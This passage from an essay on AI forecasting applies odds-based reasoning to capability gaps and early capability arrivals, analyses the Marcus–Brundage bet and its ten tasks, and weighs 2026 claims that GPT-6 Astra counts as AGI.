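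How much the essays' absence changes her odds depends only on the ratio between its probabilities in the two kinds of case. That ratio is 0.2 to 0.6, or one third, so her odds fall from 3:7 to 1:7. If she thought the essays equally likely to exist in both kinds of case, their absence would not change her odds.

### How much warning does a capability give?

Two people can disagree about what the missing essays imply because they expect different amounts of warning. Someone might think that good essays will appear only three months before human-level AI. If human-level AI arrives within 24 months, and is equally likely to arrive in any of them, the chance that the essays exist today is 3 in 24, or 12.5%. If he also gives the essays a 5% chance of existing today when human-level AI is further away, their absence lowers his probability of human-level AI within 24 months only from 30% to 28%.

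With two months left before the deadline, even someone who expects only a short warning should expect to have seen the essays already. Their absence in December 2026 is therefore strong evidence against Anthropic's date of late 2026 or early 2027, whatever order the capabilities come in. It is hardly any evidence against the median dates for HLMI in AI Impacts' surveys, which are at least 15 years away.

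The forecaster may also doubt that AI still can't write such essays. Readers often prefer AI's short fiction in blind tests, and nobody seems to have run a good blind test of essays for which AI found its own subject. If she is only 70% sure that AI lacks the skill, she should take a weighted average of her two answers, which gives 0.7 × 12.5% + 0.3 × 46%, or about 23%.

Several gaps aren't necessarily independent evidence. Suppose AI also can't design useful evaluations or choose good research questions, and each of the three gaps alone would cut her odds to a third of their previous value. If the gaps are independent, her 30% falls to 1.6%. If they all come from the same weakness in judgment, the second and third add almost no evidence, and she should stay near 12.5%.

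### Gaps that last and gaps that close

People who treat the writing gap as strong evidence point out that it has lasted. nostalgebraist asked about it in March 2025, and AI has since improved much faster at mathematics than at writing. Planned Obsolescence (2026), the blog on which Ajeya Cotra reviewed her 2025 forecasts, gives an example. Its author had given AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper in 2026 that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. But several people told the author that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper, and the author agreed that the agents' writing was still poor.

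Another argument is that the gap involves judgment, which nearly all long projects need. The same blog gave AI an 80% chance of organising a children's birthday party for about 20 guests in 2026, including invitations, food and budget. In August its author felt that AI had every component of this skill, but could find no clear case of AI doing it. Cost might explain that, since few parents would pay for the setup. It is a weaker explanation for why a 100-guest wedding was "very clearly far" from happening, since couples would pay a good deal for one. Some of these weaknesses also come back. Zvi Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has trouble understanding what users want, and writes that "we thought those days were behind us".

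The opposing argument is that critics have pointed to gaps before and the gaps have closed. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* gives several examples. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone added a third to the two already there, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker, a psychologist, noted that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially.

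Alexander adds that AI's abilities tend to rise together. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He accepts that AI will be worse than people at some things while it is better at others, but expects it to surpass people even at its weakest subjects as it continues to improve.

According to commenters in intenex's Hacker News thread, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, expected in February 2026 that AI would master ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, in about a year, and said that scores would rise fast if big labs targeted it. GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered it in September, six months after the benchmark's release, using OpenAI's own memory features. Anyone who had cut a forecast to a third in March because the best model scored 0.5% would have had to reverse the change by autumn.

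These examples show that a gap on a checkable task is weak evidence. The trophy problem, the afternoon problem and the games all have right answers that a developer can train on, so we can infer much less from them about essays, parties or research questions. Gaps in judgment can also narrow, as models' progress on METR's test of designing evaluations shows.

Alexander's argument about general improvement similarly gives a reason to expect that AI will *eventually* pass people at everything, but no date. His single factor also comes from benchmarks, which mostly leave out the skills in question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned better than GPT-4.5 but, as Altman admitted, wrote worse.

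The significance of the writing gap depends on why the earlier gaps closed. If general improvement closed them, the writing gap should close in the same way. If companies closed them one at a time by training on each, a gap they have ignored means little, but to reach human-level AI they would have to close every gap, including those they can't measure. Chollet's forecast allowed for both explanations, and Astra's score alone doesn't show which is right.

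A forecaster could reasonably treat the writing gap as moderate evidence, perhaps cutting the odds of human-level AI within two years by a third or a half. The two-thirds cut in the opening example would require a strong reason to expect essay-writing ability well before human-level AI, and there isn't one, because companies have put little effort into essays.

### When a capability comes early

The same calculation applies when a capability arrives early, but forecasters can make the opposite mistake. They may assume that the capability requires general ability, then find that AI reached it by a narrower route. The classic example is chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 but could do little else.

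Competition mathematics may be another capability whose early arrival is weak evidence that human-level AI is near. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad among its signs that human-level AI was near, along with a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. AI reached the gold standard in 2025, earlier than most forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected. It got there largely through training on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't help much with washing dishes or deciding what a customer needs.

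Suppose the forecaster had given the medal the same probabilities as the essays, 80% if human-level AI is close and 40% if not. The medal would have raised her probability that human-level AI is close from 30% to 46%. If she then realised that training on checkable answers could produce a medal almost as easily when human-level AI is not close, she might raise the 40% to 70%. The medal would then raise her probability only from 30% to 33%.

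The Planned Obsolescence author faced the same choice in August. Overall, AI was reaching the author's 2026 milestones about 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. But the author didn't automatically raise the chance of an extreme outcome, partly because the milestones were chosen for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

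That caution seems right, but it can also protect an old opinion. A forecaster who raises the 40% to 70% after seeing the medal may be doing that, or she may have learned something about training. The same is true of someone who lowers the 80% for essays after they fail to appear. Unless the forecaster wrote the figures down first, it is hard for anyone, including her, to tell which.

### Ten tasks agreed in advance

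Marcus has tried several times to settle such questions with bets. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk on his predictions about human-level AI. At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI's progress, agreed to bet against Marcus.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both will donate their amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

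At those odds, Brundage should expect to gain from the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000). Marcus would accept the odds even if he thought he would probably lose, so his taking the bet doesn't show how likely he thinks he is to win. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If Brundage loses, the odds in favour of the crowd's forecast over a 91% forecast will rise about ninefold, and if he wins, they will fall about fivefold.

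The terms don't allow ten completely separate systems, though developers may adapt a system to a task. A task counts if AI could do it with around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has attempted it. A panel of judges, whom both men must accept, can consult anyone and take months to decide. The terms exclude physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because progress in robotics is hard to predict and Brundage has paid less attention to it.

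*On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem, quotes a September 2026 post in which Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Marcus is a party to the bet, and he wrote the post before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The table gives the closest evidence for each task as of December 2026.

| Task | Closest evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | No published test of the whole task | Untested |
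| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | High scores on questions about shorter texts | Untested, probably close |
| Write engaging biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious inventions | AI writes fluently but still gets facts wrong | Not shown |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra matched people at ARC-AGI-3's games | Close |
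| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | GPT-6.2 Astra passed over twice as many legal assignments as its rival, on a test that penalises inventions | Not shown |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's new code, mostly under human direction | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | Self-published novels that sell, with unknown human help | Not met |
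| Write Oscar-quality screenplays almost unaided | No known example | Not met |
| Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries almost unaided | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's help | Arguable |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Many computer-checked proofs, including the Riemann hypothesis | Probably close |

The video-game task shows how much the wording matters. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Both games are old, and the models' training data probably included guides to them. On the card game *Slay the Spire*, agents using software built for the game won six of ten games at the easiest level and none of 21 two levels up. ARC-AGI-3's games were new, but much simpler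 than most commercial ones.

The mathematics task looks nearly complete, but Marcus and Brundage later clarified that AI must convert all the proofs in 20 papers from different fields. If failures were independent, a system that converted 95% of such proofs would pass only 36% of the time. They also limited the papers to those that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that come within a set number of extra pages of them, and left that number to be decided.

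Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so he loses if it does everything except the Pulitzer books, the Oscar screenplays and the Nobel discoveries. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of doing each of the seven easier tasks and a 30% chance of doing each of those three. If the tasks are independent, he has about a 40% chance of winning. The outcome could easily depend on whether the judges count a mathematical proof as a scientific discovery, and on how much help from a mathematician they count as "little".

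The bet's terms could be better in two ways. A few tasks are defined by words such as "engaging" and "cogent", which the judges will have to interpret years later. The bet also has no intermediate date. The earlier bet involving the olympiad medal offered people a series of two-year contracts, because a distant payout gives them little reason to be careful now.

### Is GPT-6 Astra human-level AI?

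At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted that AGI had arrived.

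Neither man defined AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. Huang had accepted a definition in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," he answered, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep that value, according to Fortune (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post didn't mention this test. No AI is known to have built such a company.

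Huang's definition of AGI implied a billion-dollar company in March but no longer did by September. Brockman's implies no particular capability, since each user can decide what counts. Under either version, the absence of good essays, unaided office work or sound research judgment can't count against the claim. In the calculation, the chance that good essays exist is then the same whether or not AGI has arrived, so the forecaster's 30% stays at 30%. Anyone who predicted "AGI 2027" without defining it, as Benaich did, can now claim to have been right.

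A loose definition is less of a problem if it is published before the claim that relies on it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, uses criteria that the firm published in August 2025, which require AI to learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. Forrester judges that Astra just meets the first of four stages. That stage requires only that AI work effectively in one domain under close supervision, though Forrester's general definition describes software that acts autonomously "across domains". Most employers would want more from a human-level worker, but anyone can check Forrester's claim against the criteria it published 13 months earlier.

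Forrester also accuses critics of making the standard for AGI harder to meet. It says that Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Forrester is right about the difficulty of the tasks. Marcus and Brundage say that an ordinary adult could do only four of them, which Roytburg misses when she presents an Oscar-quality screenplay as something a well-educated adult can write. But the ten tasks date from December 2024, before that definition appeared, so Marcus didn't invent a harder test once Astra had passed an easier one. He chose the harder of two existing tests, and people who think Astra is AGI can fairly ask why.

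ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* handles this better. The organisation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its staff had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to learn a game, but Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. They had said when they released the test, however, that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and they kept to that in September.

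Critics of the AGI claim don't always use good evidence either. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that we "absolutely have not achieved AGI" and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is an earlier model than the one in dispute. AGI Society raises a related problem with the evidence for the claim. OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, so it can't count as Astra's achievement under a definition that requires one system to do everything.

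Halperin has a better test, which nobody can redefine after the fact. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth sharply, real (after-inflation) interest rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth they expected. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, but he attributes some of that to spending on data centres and says Astra added very little. He also cites a study that found long-term US government bond yields fell on average around major model releases. This suggests investors don't expect explosive growth soon, though they could be wrong. Rates could also stay low if AI matched people at most work but companies took a decade to adopt it.
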